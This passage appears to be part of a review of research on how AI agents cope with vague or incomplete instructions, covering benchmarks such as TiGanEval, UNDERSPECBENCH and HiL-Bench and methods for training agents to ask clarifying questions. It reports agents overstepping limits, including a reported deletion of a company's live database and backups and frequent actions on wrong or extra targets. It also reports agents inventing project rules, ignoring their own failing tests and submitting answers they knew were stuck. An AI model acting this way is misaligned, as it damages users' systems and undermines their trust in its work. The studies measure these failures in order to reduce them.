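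Three agents answered complete and incomplete versions of the questions, and an AI judge scored every answer against what the complete question required. On the ResearchQA benchmark, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch scored 0.84 out of 1 with complete questions. It scored 0.76 without preferences, 0.68 without scope and 0.62 with generic words in place of technical terms. When all of this information was missing, it scored 0.33. Across the three agents and three benchmarks, removing all of it cut scores by 26% to 65%. The smaller effect of removing preferences is less certain because few questions contained any (27 of the 500 from ResearchQA, for example).

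One of the questions is about the benefits and risks of inhaling a mist of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after tonsil removal. When the mention of the operation was removed, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A surgeon would notice that change of subject immediately, but could miss a subtler one, such as a shift from children to adults.

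Checking the citations wouldn't reveal that an answer had drifted away from what the user needed. Wen and colleagues measured how often the documents cited by two agents, DR Tulu and GPT-5.4, supported the claims attached to them. With complete questions, about 50% of DR Tulu's citations did, and about 71% of GPT-5.4's. With the most heavily damaged questions, the figures were 51% and 69%, which is no significant change. If the clinic's manager asked for research on reducing complaints about waiting and got a report about hospital emergency departments, every source in it could be real and correctly summarised.

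To find the source of the drift, Wen and colleagues traced each word in the agents' searches to the user's question, an earlier search, a document the agent had already found, or none of these. When the question was damaged, fewer words came from the user and, in most cases, more came from none of these sources, which suggests that the agents were drawing on their training. This resembles the "default project" that Dorst and Cross think experienced designers have in mind. But the designers used it to notice what was unusual about a job, while the agents seem to have used it mainly to fill in missing details. The agents also found more new documents when the question was vague, but they did not use more terms from those documents in later searches, so searching more widely did little to correct the drift.

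### Do stated assumptions help?

An agent can deal with missing details by stating an assumption and carrying on. Wen and colleagues classified each response by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Every agent most often showed no sign of noticing, and agents rarely asked for clarification. GPT-5.4 asked the most, but its rate peaked at about 18% of runs, when all three kinds of information were missing. It asked in fewer than 10% of runs when only one kind was missing.

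In three of the four conditions (scope, terminology, preferences, or all three removed), runs where the agent stated its assumptions lost more quality than runs where it didn't notice anything missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps probably differed between the two groups of runs, so the result isn't a good reason for agents to keep their assumptions to themselves. If a question about a skin disease loses the words "moderate-to-severe", an agent may not notice, and its answer may cover severe cases anyway. DR Tulu got full marks on a question like this with and without those words. If a question about a particular species of fungus mentions only "a fungus", the gap is obvious and the agent is likely to guess wrong.

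The judge gives equally wrong reports the same low mark whether or not they state their assumptions, so the results are very weak evidence about whether stated assumptions help readers. A fair test would use the same question with details removed and compare answers with and without an instruction to state assumptions. It would also measure how much users benefit from having a specific assumption to correct.

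### When the owner doesn't know either

In the experiments so far, the agent could in principle recover the missing detail by asking the user a single question. That wouldn't work with the online shop owner Liu and colleagues describe, who doesn't realise that retrying the timed-out payments would charge customers twice.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind (40 in software engineering and 24 in research) for their benchmark, TiGanEval. Each task has five true requirements, and the owner's first instruction never covers more than two of them and covers none in 39% of the tasks. An AI model plays the owner and can answer questions only from the owner's partial understanding. The agent can discover everything else from the project's files and records or by running experiments.

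Each model worked under three conditions. In the *full* condition, the instruction stated all five requirements. In the *evidence* condition, the model got the owner's partial instruction, along with a system prompt saying that the owner's messages are evidence and may be wrong about causes. In the *literal* condition, it got the partial instruction and an order to do only what the owner explicitly requested. The table gives results for five of the eight frontier models after their first submission:

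| Model | Requirements met, literal | Requirements met, evidence | Requirements met, full | Tasks with all five met, evidence | Tasks with all five met, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 47.5% | 69.4% | 94.1% | 28.1% | 81.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 34.7% | 68.8% | 92.2% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.6% | 58.4% | 93.1% | 10.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 31.9% | 48.8% | 88.8% | 10.9% | 64.1% |
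| GPT-5.6-Luna | 25.9% | 41.6% | 84.1% | 3.1% | 60.9% |

When the eight models received only the owner's partial instruction, the share of tasks on which they met all five requirements was 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with the full instruction. They did most of the work when the requirements were spelled out, so their main failure was not finding the requirements for themselves.

Prompting the models to treat the instruction as evidence raised the share of individual requirements met by 16 to 34 points over the literal condition. On that measure, the evidence prompt closed nearly three fifths of the gap between the literal and full results for Kimi-K3, and just over a quarter for GPT-5.6-Luna. The gain can't be compared directly with the loss of 53 to 67 points, because the loss counts only tasks where the model met all five requirements.

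A user who adds "treat my instructions as evidence" to a prompt should not expect to gain 34 points, though. The literal condition is stricter than ordinary use because it forbids the model from inferring anything or fixing any other problem. Liu and colleagues designed it as a control to isolate the effect of inference, and did not test the models without an instruction about whether to infer.

The models did worse on research tasks, even after accounting for their greater difficulty. With the partial instruction, they achieved 56% to 81% of their full score on software tasks but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a missed software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs the program. Missing a research requirement, such as which control to include, usually causes no error, so the agent has to infer the requirement from the records. Similarly,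 an agent would have to read the clinic's complaint forms to learn that patients are upset about the wait, because a furniture plan that ignores this won't cause an error.

### Learning from complaints

After a failed submission, the simulated owner describes something that went wrong in use, and the agent can try again, for a maximum of four submissions. This raised every frontier model's score, but none scored as high as it did with the full instruction.

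Owners report the symptoms they notice rather than the rules the program must follow. In one task, the owner notices that a connection stays open after the program finishes reading a response. The requirement is that the program close the connection exactly once, whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, and never read from it afterwards. An agent that fixes only the case in the complaint will fail again. Across the eight frontier models, agents fixed 45% of the reported requirements at the next submission and another 15% at the one after. The same models met most of the remaining 40% when the full instruction stated the rule.

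Liu and colleagues describe a task whose owner, Marek, wants a nightly check that reports when a company's servers no longer match their approved settings. He states only one of the five requirements, by mentioning that an earlier script raised false alarms because the servers had listed their settings in a different order. GPT-5.6-Luna met only that requirement at first. After Marek complained that the list repeated the same problem several times, Luna looked at records it had not used before, removed the duplicates and, in doing so, also met a requirement that nobody had mentioned. It met all five on the fourth submission. GPT-5.6-Sol met two of the five at first and never met more, resubmitting unchanged work twice.

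Missing information was not the most common reason for failure. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs, including some by small models that often got stuck in loops. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a documented project rule with one it had made up, and kept to it through later submissions. In 21, the agent's own test showed the fault, but the agent never corrected the work. In ten, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. Longer access to the files would not have helped much in these cases, because the agents had already seen the evidence or could easily have looked it up.

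### Planning first did not close the gap

Many coding agents offer a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before it changes anything. This might help an agent that starts work too soon. Liu and colleagues tested plan mode on three models. While planning, the models could read files, run experiments and ask the owner questions, but they could not edit the project.

GPT-5.6-Luna met slightly more of the requirements with a plan (45.9% instead of 41.6%) but completed no more tasks. The other two met fewer requirements with a plan, with Kimi-K3 falling from 68.8% to 55.3% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 66.3% to 55.0%. The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan that covered only part of the job, and then carried it out.

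The designers Dorst and Cross studied changed their understanding of the problem as they developed solutions. A plan written before the agent has built anything may cut that process short, although Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also tested only one simple version of plan mode, in which the user never reviews the plan. At the clinic, a plan might help mainly by letting the manager read it and object to the fabric chairs.

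### Acting on the wrong thing

A poor report or a failed test wastes time, but the jobs system administrators give agents can do lasting damage. In 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS while working on a test copy of the company's systems. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* as an example of an instruction that left its limits unstated, and they built a benchmark, UNDERSPECBENCH, to study the problem systematically.

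Ji and colleagues tested agents on 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, undoing a release or silencing an alert, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Within each family, they kept the computer system and the correct action the same and varied only the instruction. They used four levels of clarity about the action the user wanted, four levels of certainty about its target, and two levels of potential damage, which gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts. The agents worked without asking anyone to approve their commands. A program then compared the system before and after to identify what had changed.

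Unclear targets caused by far the most trouble. With the clearest wording, the instruction names one exact object. With the vaguest, it says something like "the old one" when several objects fit. These figures cover only runs in which the agent took action:

| Result when the agent acted | Target fully named | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Acted on a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
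| Did more than the task needed | 31.4% | 87.0% |

The last two rows overlap, since an agent can choose the wrong object and also do too much to it. A low success rate is expected with the vaguest targets because the agent often couldn't know which object the user meant. Agents acted anyway, which is more worrying. With these targets, the most cautious combination of model and software acted in 36% of runs, and the least cautious in 81%.

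Across all levels of wording, agents went wrong in at least one of these ways in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Counting the runs in which they did nothing, the figure is 27% to 46%, which is the better guide to how often such an instruction leads to an unwanted change. Vagueness about the action did less harm than vagueness about the target. If the user could be referring to only one thing, an agent can often work out what to do with it.

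Hints of danger made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs where the wording suggested a small, contained system and in 64.0% where it suggested a shared or live one. Under the value-of-information rule, asking a question is much more worthwhile when a mistake can't be undone, so the agents should have held back far more often in the second case. However, the hint was only in the wording, and an agent might respond more strongly to actual customer data.

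The type of system also mattered. Agents went beyond what was necessary in 60% to 77% of runs when a task involved infrastructure that many services share, such as the rules that direct web traffic, compared with 14% to 38% on more self-contained tasks. A change to a shared rule affects everything that depends on it, even if the instruction was about one server.

Ji and colleagues tested relatively small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, so the rates may well be lower for the most capable models. They also note that real workplaces have approval steps, and that staff often know from context which object a colleague means. They advise users to name the exact target and to keep a person in the loop for shared systems. For the clinic's manager, an instruction like "get rid of the old chairs" is risky if the storeroom also holds a second set that a doctor wants to keep.

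### Every gap had an answer

The main weakness of these experiments is that researchers made the gaps and fixed the right answer before the agent started, which they had to do to have something to score. Pu and colleagues treat the original prompt as what the user wants, and Wen and colleagues do the same with the complete question. Ji and colleagues allow one correct action per task, and concede that an agent may occasionally get no credit for a different but defensible action. The owner in Liu and colleagues' tasks can be mistaken, but the project itself determines every requirement.

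Design theory gives good reasons to doubt that real briefs work this way. Rittel and Webber argued that for some problems nobody can state what is needed before having a solution in mind. This objection applies even to the 203 pairs of research questions, the most natural material in these studies. If a junior researcher's final question contains a technical term, the researcher may have learned it from the first report, and may have changed the question because of what the report said. Wen and colleagues' analysis counts such additions as information missing from the first question, but the researcher could equally have discovered them only after asking it.

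Deleting words from a prompt can produce an unstated requirement, and Liu and colleagues add requirements that the owner has never thought of or has got wrong. Tacit or unformed requirements are much harder to produce by deletion, because whoever wrote the full prompt had already found the words and made the decision. Nothing in these benchmarks closely resembles "calm but not cold", or a children's corner that the manager hasn't considered. The evidence that missing details cause damage is therefore strongest for gaps that have a definite answer, which should be easier to fill.

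Even the full descriptions are not always complete. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 4,487 runs that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks, and found that 34.4% broke a requirement of the prompt that the tests had not checked. One of the five is SWE-Bench Pro, which Pu and colleagues used as a source of fully specified tasks. Some requirements were only implied, so Yao and colleagues had to decide whether a failure was the agent's fault or the prompt's. They blamed the prompt if most of the models that passed the official tests had missed the same unstated requirement. This rule is practical, but it means that whether a prompt counts as complete depends partly on what current models infer.

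Grading against a fixed answer also leaves no room for reframing the task. In the litter-bin study, the two designers with the highest scores had both questioned the scope of the assignment and considered widening it. An agent that widened its task in these experiments would usually lose marks or gain none, even if a client would have been delighted with the result, because no client sees the work.

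## Whether AI agents ask the right questions, and whether they can be trained to

An agent that can ask questions may still ask too few, ask about the wrong things, or ask so many that the user could have done the job faster alone. A pass rate doesn't distinguish these failures, and an agent can pass by correctly guessing a missing detail. Researchers have therefore begun to score the questions as well as the finished work, and some have used these scores to train models.

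### How to score a question

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 tasks. Half are software repairs, and half are questions to answer by querying a database in SQL. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps, a value is missing, such as how short a racing pit stop must be to count as "quick". In 36%, a phrase has several reasonable meanings, such as "countries in the Middle East". In the other 22%, instructions conflict, as when a request for statistics about northern Californian schools names schools in the south.

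Most gaps become visible only once work has begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when it could explore the databases and documentation, but 11% when Trinh and colleagues gave it only the task descriptions and the option to ask questions. An agent that asks all its questions before starting will therefore miss most of the gaps.

The agent asks through a tool, and a second AI model compares each question with a stored list of the gaps. If the question targets one, the agent gets the stored answer. Otherwise the reply is "irrelevant question". This gives two scores:

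- *Question precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap.
- *Gap recall* is the share of the gaps that the agent's questions resolve.

Trinh and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which they call Ask-F1:

> Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent asks fifty questions, of which four identify a different gap each. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

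Ask-F1 counts every gap equally, but the value-of-information rule would weight each one by the expected loss from guessing. The difference matters little in HiL-Bench, because the annotators used only gaps that would spoil the result and that an agent could not realistically fill by guessing. They discarded any task that models passed more than 5% of the time without asking.

Studies can also score questions by how long the conversation takes. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) records the turn at which an agent clarifies each missing premise. GPT-5-Coder needed 1.5 turns on average and Qwen2.5-Coder 2.4.

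### What the leading models did

Trinh and colleagues tested four models with all the missing information supplied, and again with the option to ask for it. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Passed, full information | Passed, option to ask | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
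| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

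The pass rates fall so steeply partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task. If the chances are independent, an agent with an 80% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four only 41% of the time.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although a typical task has nearly four gaps. More than half of their questions were good, but they mostly proceeded on a wrong assumption. When a request concerned mentorship badges, for example, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task and found most of the gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions did not address one. On software tasks, it asked only 2.7 questions and found fewer gaps.

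Claude Opus 4.6 did best on SQL. On software tasks it asked about as many questions, but only a quarter of them addressed missing information. Trinh and colleagues also report that Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. When Claude had no way to ask questions, this happened in nine of the only 20 SQL failures where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. With the question tool available, it happened in eight of 20.

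These patterns can change quickly, though Trinh and colleagues describe them as stable traits of each model family. In the paper's extended results, which cover both kinds of task, GPT-5.4 found 25% of the gaps and GPT-5.5 found 53%.

Newer models do much better still. In December 2026, Muse Wonder led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. The page doesn't label the score, but nearly every score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 300, so it is probably the pass rate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 there but 24 in the paper, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Within the ranking, the top two models scored about twice as high as Opus 4.6. But newer models don't always score higher than older ones, as Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3 and its predecessor, Claude Opus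 4.7, scored 41.7.

Some AI models that program well still struggle when information is missing. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 but 57.0 on HiL-Bench. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and in the software around the model, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much Opus 5 loses by asking badly, but weak programming is unlikely to explain most of it.

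### Noticing a gap and using the answer

An agent needs to notice when information is missing and make good use of the answer when it asks for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested these abilities separately. GPT-4o shortened each of 500 bug reports from real software into a vague summary. It also played the user, answering the agent's questions only from the full report.

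In the first experiment, agents that received a summary had to ask questions, and every model fixed significantly more faults than it did from the summary alone. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 89% of the pass rate it had with full reports, Claude Sonnet 3.5 about 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. These percentages include faults the models could already fix from the summary alone, so they overstate how much of the lost performance the questions recovered.

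In the second experiment, agents received either a full report or a summary and could decide for themselves whether to ask. An agent that always or never asked would be right half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 74% of the time when the prompt merely allowed questions, and 89% when the prompt called them critical to success. Other models reacted differently to the same wording:

- Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the prompt encouraged it.
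- Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best with moderate encouragement (84%). With the strongest wording, it asked needless questions about 36% of the full reports.
- DeepSeek-v2 asked less as the encouragement increased.

These models are old by now, but the instruction "ask me if anything is unclear" may still affect different agents differently.

The Claude Sonnet models asked better questions, exploring the code first and then asking about what they could not find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned roughly as much from an average of four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting the fault would not know. A good agent at the clinic would likewise read the cleaning policy before asking about fabric, and would not ask the manager for the upholstery's fire rating.

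### Models that recognise ambiguity but don't ask

Some models don't ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they almost always answered it. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5% of ambiguous questions. None of the models tested was much newer than GPT-4.1.

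Su and Cardie blame training, in which people reward answers that look helpful, but they did not test this explanation, and there are other possible ones. Some of the models' apparent recognition of ambiguity may be a tendency to say "ambiguous" whenever a prompt raises the possibility, since several also called more than half of the *clear* questions ambiguous when they had no background passages to read. Answering at once is also often reasonable for a factual question, because a user who meant a different Annie can say so in seconds, but it is less reasonable for an agent about to order 24 chairs.

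Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask. Su and Cardie think the passages make a question look answerable, even when nothing in them shows which meaning the user intended. An agent with a folder of clinic documents may be overconfident for the same reason.

A user could take advantage of the difference between judging and answering by telling the agent to list what is unclear in the brief before it starts work. The list will probably include some points that are already clear, but the user can skip those quickly.

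### When to ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 of Pu and colleagues' damaged tasks and estimated how many steps each would take with the full prompt. They then supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of those steps, whether or not the agent had noticed the gap. The table shows the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts.

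| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was worth nearly as much as having the full prompt, but most of that benefit was gone by the 30% mark. Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which C is the share of the agent's work so far that depends on the missing detail. An answer is worth at most 1 − C of what it would have been worth at the start, because the agent cannot recover the work it has already committed. C rises quickly when the goal is missing, because nearly everything depends on it,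 and more slowly when the missing detail is an input, such as which file to use, that affects only some of the steps.

The results for software repairs fit this model less well, since late answers still helped a lot. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking, but on SWE-Bench Pro even an answer 90% of the way through was better than none. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents did so badly even with full prompts that timing made little visible difference.

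Gulati and colleagues also looked at when agents chose to ask questions in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2's questions were often specific, such as whether "quarter" meant a financial or calendar quarter, but an agent that asks this halfway through a report may have to start again.

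An agent can ask about the goal immediately and about details as they come up. This follows the advice to ask early and allows for the finding in HiL-Bench that most gaps are invisible at the start. For the clinic, the agent should ask whether fewer complaints matter more than a smarter room before it draws anything. It can wait to ask which floor plan is current until it has looked through the files.

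### Rewarding every useful question

Researchers have also tried to train models to ask better questions, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The methods differ mainly in what they score.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on HiL-Bench tasks. They did not use Ask-F1 itself as the reward, because a single score at the end gives a model little idea which questions were good. They used this reward instead:

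1. The model gains 0.3 for each question that targets a gap.
2. It loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one already settled.
3. At the end, it gains the share of the gaps it found, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a task has four gaps, and the model asks five questions, three of which hit different gaps. It earns 0.9 for the hits, loses 0.2 for the misses and gains 0.75 at the end, for a total of 1.45. A model that asks nothing earns 0. Each new hit in this task is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question raises the model's expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a new gap. This encourages a model that asks too little to ask more, but a busy manager may not like an agent whose questions miss five times out of six.

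Trinh and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 SQL tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested both on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and pass rates all rose. Each version also asked better questions about the kind of task it wasn't trained on, although these gains were smaller. They conclude that the model learned a general skill of noticing what it cannot work out.

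This transfer is encouraging, but both kinds of task used the same question tool, and the annotators planted the gaps by the same rules, so the model may partly have learned how HiL-Bench tasks are built. The test set also had only 30 tasks, so a difference of three tasks changes the pass rate by ten points.

### Rewarding questions that people can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) considered both what information an agent needs and which questions a user can answer. They removed different kinds of information from software reports, tested an agent on 700 of the incomplete versions, and estimated how much each kind contributed to success. Information about the error itself contributed most, though the estimates' margins of error overlap. They also argue that people often omit less valuable information, but this is hard to assess because the paper's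 text and table are inconsistent about which kind is missing most often.

The original report stood in for what a user knows. Answerable questions, such as "Which Python version?", tended to be about something the user could see, copy or try. A question like "What is the middleware execution order?" typically isn't answerable, because it concerns the inner workings of the program.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues first trained Qwen3 8B on 3,000 examples of good questions, then used reinforcement learning. The reward scores the set of questions the model asks about a report in four stages:

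1. What share of the questions does the report not already answer?
2. What share are specific to this report, rather than templates or near-duplicates?
3. What share could the user answer?
4. How important, on average, is the information they ask for?

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that scores too low at any stage gets no reward and isn't scored at the later ones. The order matters because users can easily answer a question that the report already answers. Without the first stage, the model could score well by asking for facts it already had.

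The trained model was tested on 250 reports from software projects that were not in the training data. A separate agent wrote all the code, so only the questions differed.

| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained 8B model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

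The trained model led GPT-5 by only three reports, effectively a tie, but it asked 41% fewer questions. Its questions recovered three quarters of the performance lost to missing information. In one case about unwanted spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked about the typesetting program's internal spacing, while the trained model asked for screenshots.

Without the third stage of the reward, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than asking nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think unanswerable questions clutter the material the coding agent works from. They may be right, but the drop is surprisingly large given that the answerable share of questions fell only from 37% to 34%. Even the full training left most questions unanswerable by this measure, so a real user would still often have to reply "I don't know".

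### Learning when people will answer only a few questions

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model for users who soon tire of questions. The task was to describe an image for an image generator, and the training went like this:

1. One AI model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate details. Another hides between one and 15 of them and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
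2. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, reads the request and may ask as many questions as there are hidden details. A simulated user answers only what it asks. In one version of the training, this user may stop answering at any point.
3. The assistant writes a full description. The reward is the share of the hidden details it includes.
4. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training favours the attempts that score above their average. A detail that every attempt could guess without asking therefore earns no special credit.

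With a patient simulated user, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. Training with an impatient simulated user gave no clear advantage, even when the test user was also impatient.

M R and colleagues then tested the model with 76 people, each of whom did six rounds, half with the trained model and half with the untrained one. In each round, participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered the model's questions until they chose to stop. They answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their images were also closer to the photographs on an automatic measure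 of similarity, but this doesn't show that people liked the images more. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so part of the reduction came from asking for more at once.

This is better evidence than the other two training studies, because real people wrote the requests and decided when to stop. But it covers only one kind of task and compares the trained model only with its untrained version.

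The model was worse at deciding how much to ask. When M R and colleagues let it choose when to stop, it asked too few questions, and the share of hidden details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) found a similar problem in dialogues where a model must work out which object a person means. When an ideal questioner would need three questions, models trained with two common forms of reinforcement learning asked the right number and then answered correctly in only 25% and 20% of cases, compared with 48% for a model trained only on worked examples.

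Crediting each question separately, as the HiL-Bench reward does, may help. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards the agent for information gained along the way as well as for the final answer.

### Questions with no stored answer

These scores, like those from the experiments with damaged tasks, all depend on a right answer fixed in advance. Every gap in HiL-Bench must have one exact resolution. ClarifyCodeBench, the benchmark used in *CONTRA* (2026), compares an agent's questions with a stored list of good ones. In the image study, the right answer was a photograph. This is a fair test when requirements are *unstated*, because the client has the answer. HiL-Bench's conflicting instructions also test whether an agent notices, as good designers do, that a brief's requirements can't all be met.

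Skilled designers also ask questions meant to change how a client sees the problem. For example, a designer might ask the clinic's manager whether the old chairs would still bother patients who knew exactly how long they had to wait. The manager has no answer ready. In HiL-Bench, an agent that asked this would get the reply "irrelevant question" and lose 0.1 from its training reward. *Asking What Matters* would count the question as unanswerable. In the image study, it would recover no hidden detail and would use up one of the few questions the user will answer. Training on these rewards could therefore make an agent less likely to help a client reframe a problem.

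Some of Eris's generative questions would do better. "What if a child is sick on one of the seats?" might count in HiL-Bench, where a question passes if a helpful person would naturally reply with the stored answer. "What would make you send a chair back?" would probably fail, because the rules exclude broad questions that don't target a specific gap. But broad questions are most useful when the agent has no idea what is missing.

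There is little evidence that such questions improve designs, but none of the experiments shows that they waste time. The training rewards discourage them mainly because a program can't easily grade them.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer to how designers work. Its simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and adds requirements over several rounds. On 75 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 50.7% with a full specification to 26.7% with this user, and GPT-5.5's fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Forgetting a requirement the user had mentioned earlier was one of the two most common reasons for failure. But the simulated user has all the requirements from the start and reveals them gradually, so the agent's questions can't change what the user wants.

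To test for that, researchers would need clients who can change their minds. M R and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had a fixed picture to aim at, and call for experiments with preferences that evolve. Researchers could score such an experiment by the measure of success in the clinic's brief, which is half as many complaints after six months. An agent whose question led the manager to put up a screen with waiting times would get credit if complaints fell, even if no list of stored answers mentioned a screen.

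## How AI agents handle client commissions and engineering briefs

Freelance commissions are closer to a designer's situation than prompts with a detail deleted, because a client wanted the work and paid for it. Researchers have turned such commissions into tests for AI agents, first across many kinds of remote work and then for software alone. An experiment with engineering briefs shows that an agent's work can pass every technical check and still solve the wrong problem.

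### A hundred paid jobs and a simulated client

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, turned 100 software jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, into tasks for AI agents. Each client had paid at least $4,000 in total. Several of the researchers work for Upwork, and they had the messages between the clients and their freelancers. GPT-6 Astra went through these messages and listed the requirements that mattered, including some that the client had only implied. Each task then has three stages:

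1. *Questioning.* The agent gets the client's incomplete request and some project files. It can read the files and put as many questions as it likes to a simulated client, which has the full requirements. It can't build anything yet.
2. *Building.* Once the agent decides that it has asked enough, it writes the software without further help. The task counts as passed only if the software passes every test.
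3. *Test of understanding.* In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers about five questions on what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. Another model marks each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

The last two stages are kept separate because the builder could infer from a question about which cancellations qualify that some don't. Scores such as Ask-F1 measure whether a question identifies missing information, while the test of understanding shows whether the agent understood the answer.

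Another model checks the simulated client's replies before the agent sees them. It sent back 561 of the 4,418 replies, and just over half of those contained a mistake, even though the simulated client had been given the requirements. A real client often answers from memory, and nobody checks the reply. The results therefore probably overstate how much asking questions helps.

### What asking recovered

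Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions. The understanding score gives half credit for partly correct answers.

| Model and measure | No contact with client | After asking | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, understanding | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
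| GLM-5.3 Flash, understanding | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

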